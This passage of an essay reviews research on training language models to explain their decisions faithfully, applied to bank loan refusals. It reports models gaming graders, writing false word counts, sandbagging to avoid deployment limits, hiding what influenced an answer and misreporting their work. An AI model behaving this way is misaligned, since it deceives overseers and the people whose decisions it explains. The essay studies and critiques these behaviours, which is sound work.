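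Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton studied this question in jury selection in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (2007). Students, law students and practising lawyers played a prosecutor who had one strike left and had to choose between two possible jurors. The researchers varied which of the two was black. Participants struck a juror more often when he was black, but they seldom mentioned race and instead cited some other fact from his profile. The design can show the influence of race only across a group, because a participant asked to choose again with the races switched would remember the first choice.

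### What carries over to AI systems

The main weakness of comparing jurors is that any two people inevitably differ. A language model can decide the same application more than once, so rerunning Ms Novak's with one entry changed avoids this problem.

The older method is still useful to an auditor who has the files but can't run the model. Suppose the bank said it refused an applicant because her debts were 40% of her income. The auditor looks through 400 approved applications and finds 60 with debts at least that high, so her debts alone can't explain the refusal. The bank may answer that those 60 applicants had all held their jobs for years, but that would reveal the reason it should have put in her refusal letter.

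The *Chenery* rule would also work well for AI explanations. If a bank had to defend a refusal on the reason given in its letter, it could not have the model write a new letter each time someone refuted the last one. The bank could still refuse the applicant again for a new reason, as the commission did in *Chenery*, but she would at least get a new decision, and a regulator could count how often the bank's first reasons failed.

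Shifting explanations count less against a language model than against a prosecutor, because a model's answers vary by chance. But they still limit how far anyone can trust the letters. If six of ten drafts name her debts as the main reason and four name her job, at least four are wrong.

The closest equivalent to the Georgia file is the bank's own record of the instructions it tried and dropped, the drafts it didn't send, and the results of its tests. These could show that somebody at the bank knew about a problem, but not what determined the model's decision, since the model has no private list of its own. *Batson* also relies heavily on watching the witness, which doesn't work here because a model writes a false letter as fluently as a true one and shows no discomfort.

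*Batson* also tests for intent, but a model can mark people down for their postcode without anyone at the bank or the provider intending it. Washington's test of whether race could have been a factor suits such a system better.

If a regulator applied a list of suspect reasons only to the reasons given in the letters, it would favour banks whose models leave postcodes out of their explanations. The presumption should apply to any factor that changes the decision when it is varied and the auditor reruns the application, whether or not that factor appears in the letter.

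## Training models to explain themselves faithfully

A developer can retrain a model that explains itself badly, but ordinary training is not enough. Rewarding correct answers made models disclose planted hints more often, but only up to a plateau. The first attempts to train specifically for faithfulness did little better. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2024 study tried three methods, including further training on examples, and found marginal gains that did not carry over from one benchmark to another. More recent work rewards faithfulness directly.

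### A reward for naming what changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual test into a reward. One of their examples concerns Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer "to be helpful". If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the answer might change to "to take credit". Training on such a pair works as follows:

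1. Put both versions to the model and record whether the answer changes.
2. Show the model the altered question with its answer, and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Search each explanation for the inserted word.
4. Award a point if the word changed the answer and the explanation contains it, or if the word made no difference and the explanation leaves it out. Otherwise award nothing.
5. Adjust the model so that explanations that scored above the average of the 16 become more likely.

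The insertion changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that either always or never repeated the inserted word would get half the points. In a second version of the experiment, the insertion was someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they always go together. If half the insertions change the answer and the model mentions half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means it correctly mentions or omits an insertion about 83% of the time.

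| Insertion | Model | Before training | After, familiar datasets | After, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Someone's opinion | Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Someone's opinion | Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The gains on new questions from the training datasets are large. On new datasets, training with random words barely helped, while training with opinions helped Llama somewhat and Qwen a great deal. But the opinions in the new datasets came from the same short list of templates, so Qwen's 0.69 shows that it could apply what it had learned to new questions, not that it could recognise a new kind of influence.

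Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. Llama trained on opinions rose from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words, and Qwen did not improve. The paper's discussion reverses the 0.18 result, reporting it as a gain on opinions after training on random words, and presents it as a hint that the model had learned a general rule. The full results in the appendix don't support that, because training on random words left Llama at 0.06 on opinions.

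Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen learned to do this for random words, with a correlation of 0.55 on familiar datasets. But models trained this way still failed to mention the influence when they explained their answers, so a model that can detect an influence won't necessarily disclose it.

### What earned the points

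The reward depended on a crude word search, as two examples in the appendix show. In one, the researchers inserted the adverb "tutorially" into an answer option about giving directions, and the model switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training on random words, Llama explained that the person would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't acknowledge that the word had any effect, but it earned the point because it contains the word.

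In the other example, inserting "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe". Before any training, Qwen explained that the original statement did not mention smiling. That looks like the real reason, but the explanation received no credit because Qwen wrote "smiling" instead of "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen gave much the same explanation with the exact word and received credit.

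Some of the measured gain may therefore come from models learning to repeat a word. Cheah and colleagues concede that their search can miss paraphrases. They checked whether the trained models copied more of the question in general and found no significant increase, but one extra word would barely affect that result.

The explanations also became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Cheah and colleagues call this a risk-averse strategy, since a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention something irrelevant. A lender's letters might become shorter too, which would be fine as long as they kept the principal reasons.

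Another problem is that the researchers determined before training which insertions changed the model's answers, and did not update this as the model changed. By the end of training, some of those insertions might no longer have had an effect. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from changes in the model's decisions rather than from more faithful explanations of them.

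### Rewarding reasoning that makes a model predictable

A reward can test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior, instead of searching the explanation for words. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model two-option questions with a planted hint. A second model read the question, reasoning and answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. The reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right, so it had to show correctly whether the hint had influenced the answer.

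On one dataset, the share of hint-driven answers that the observer caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, far larger than the models Cheah and colleagues used. In one example, a user had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and suggested that this wasn't wrong. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion but justified agreeing with her on moral grounds alone, without disclosing that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

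The trained model still deferred to the user. Hase and Potts reward the model for disclosing whatever it relied on, without discouraging that reliance. Similarly, a lender's model could learn to disclose that it marks people down for their postcode and keep doing it. An auditor would still prefer that model, because the disclosure makes it possible to challenge the practice.

Training that compares a model's attempts with one another teaches it nothing when they all make the same mistake, because none scores better than the rest. Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into this in *Why2Speak*, where a model learning when to speak up in a group conversation sometimes made the same wrong choice in every attempt at a case. A model that leaves the postcode out of all 16 explanations would have the same problem. Hase and Potts address this by having the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning to admit what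 influenced it, then training it on the rewritten version. Their method reached a given score about five times faster than comparing attempts alone.

They held back six kinds of hint from training as a check. Their score is the square root of OpenAI's g-mean², so it reflects both the observer's catches and its false alarms. For the largest model they trained, Qwen3-235B, the score on the unseen hints doubled from 35% to 70%. A smaller model trained on exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. This is much better evidence against mere memorising than Cheah and colleagues have, but it has limits:

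- Training barely helped with hints against an option, such as a computer comment that marked it as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. It would be worth knowing whether the same weakness affects facts that count against a loan applicant.
- When the second question was a related one instead of the same one without a hint, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers, not from better reasoning.
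- Training on one of these two kinds of test did not improve results on the other.

Hase and Potts also grade the chain of thought directly, which Korbak and colleagues warned could make it less reliable as evidence. Hase and Potts reward the model for admissions, which is less dangerous than rewarding it for looking harmless, but an auditor then has to rely on the quality of the grader.

### Models with known preferences

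Because the true reason for a model's choice was not known, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created one in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented decisions for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and Macbeth chose the flat with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character without showing them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models had actually adopted.

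When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the trained models gave answers that correlated with their adopted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original models, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and as likely to favour a small flat as a large one. Nor could they have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, which they had made in separate conversations.

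The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled. The best result reported for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

This experiment is the most encouraging for lending because a credit decision also weighs several attributes against one another. But a correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a letter based on such a report could easily name the wrong principal reason. The last test is less conclusive than the others because the new characters' preferences were not random, so common sense could have helped the models. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices of this type, and don't know whether the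 models introspect or learned to describe each preference while acquiring it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interpretability tools to find out what was happening inside a model, then trained the model to describe it in words. A model trained to explain itself generally did so better than a different model trained to explain it, even a more capable one. This suggests that the model has some access to its own workings, though such training can teach it only what the tools identify correctly.

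### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate report that the model writes after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

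The separation matters because a model that loses its reward by admitting a fault learns not to admit faults. Suppose a model cheated on a programming task, fooled the grader and earned 10 points for its answer. It earns 4 more if the judge considers its report honest. The judge believes a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. With a combined reward, the model loses the 10 points for its answer if it admits cheating or if the judge disbelieves its denial.

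| Report after cheating | Expected points, combined reward | Expected points, separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| Denies it | 7 | 12 |

When a model's confession and its answer are rewarded separately, admitting misconduct earns more reward than denying it whenever the judge is more likely to believe a true admission than a false denial, regardless of the reward for the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect this condition to hold in most cases. A model that cheated on a test can show how it cheated, and the judge only has to check that account.

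A model can still earn more reward by cheating. In an example from Barak and colleagues, a model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Under the scheme above, an honest attempt earns 1 point on average and cheating earns 5, whatever the model later confesses. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

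One experiment addresses the worry that a model will learn to fool the judge. OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge that counted words poorly. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge accepted the false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

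This evidence is good for faults that are easy to point out. The argument is weaker when a judge can't tell whether a denial is true, as might happen with long, complicated work. A capable model could learn which denials succeed, or confess to something trivial and leave out the serious fault.

In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues found other weaknesses. After training, confessions appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor given the confession did worse than one given the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but not volunteer anything else.

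Lenders mostly need to know what influenced a decision, which is where confessions did badly. A bank could make an accurate confession more likely by explicitly forbidding its model to use postcodes, so that using one would be a violation to report. It would also have to avoid punishing confessions. If it chooses between two models by keeping the one that confesses less often, it brings back the combined reward through selection.

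### Has the model only learned the test?

In held-out checks, training usually carried over to new questions and sometimes to new hints of a familiar type, but hardly ever to a different kind of influence. A postcode on a loan form resembles neither a stray adverb nor a teacher's opinion, so none of these results shows that a model would disclose the postcode's influence.

A lender has an easier task than a developer who wants faithful explanations of everything, because the lender knows the 20 entries on its form and can train the model on changes to them. The danger is that the lender then reports success on the same entries it used for training.

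A reward can also measure the wrong thing. Mendi and Bent rewarded their model when truncating its reasoning changed its decision, on the theory that this showed the decision depended on the reasoning. But a model can depend on having written some text, regardless of its content. To separate the two, they compare the real reasoning with neutral filler. They also warn that two training runs with the same reward can differ by chance, so one successful run may prove little.

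Even a model that passes new tests may be honest only because it expects honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used invented documents to teach a model what its grader rewarded. When the model believed that the grader valued finishing the task over honesty, it broke an explicit promise in 87% of cases, far more often than when it believed the reverse. Tests of trained explanations should therefore include cases where the model has reason to think nobody is grading its honesty.

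### What a regulator could ask for

If a provider claims to have trained its model to explain itself faithfully, a regulator could ask for:

1. **The reward.** The provider should disclose exactly what earned points, with a random sample of explanations that did. Reading a few would have exposed the problem with "tutorially". *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, though so far only for small models.
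2. **Tests on influences left out of training.** The provider could train on 15 of the form's 20 entries, and the auditor could test the other five after training has ended.
3. **Two error rates for each factor.** One is how often the explanation omits a factor that mattered, and the other is how often it names one that didn't. An average over all factors could hide a model that never mentions postcodes.
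4. **New measurements on the finished model.** These should establish what now influences its decisions and whether training changed them.
5. **Repeated training runs.** The provider should also show results for the version that customers use, since a later update could undo the training.

OpenAI's work on confessions seems to be the closest a commercial provider has come to this. OpenAI tested the method on unfamiliar tasks and reported some failures, but the model was experimental and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. The tests also mostly measure whether a model admits breaking instructions, not whether it can name the facts it based a decision on.

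OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra follows part of the second request, because OpenAI built two of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions after training had ended. The card also compares how often models misreport their work. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about four times as often as Astra, and it was ten times as likely to leave out that a search tool was broken. These results concern what a model did, which can be confirmed from a log, so a bank would need a different test to find out whether its refusal letters give the true reasons.

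A provider could hardly claim that such a test is too expensive. Hase and Potts have published their code, with a small version of the experiment that costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. The provider would have to adapt it to loan applications and pay more for a larger model.
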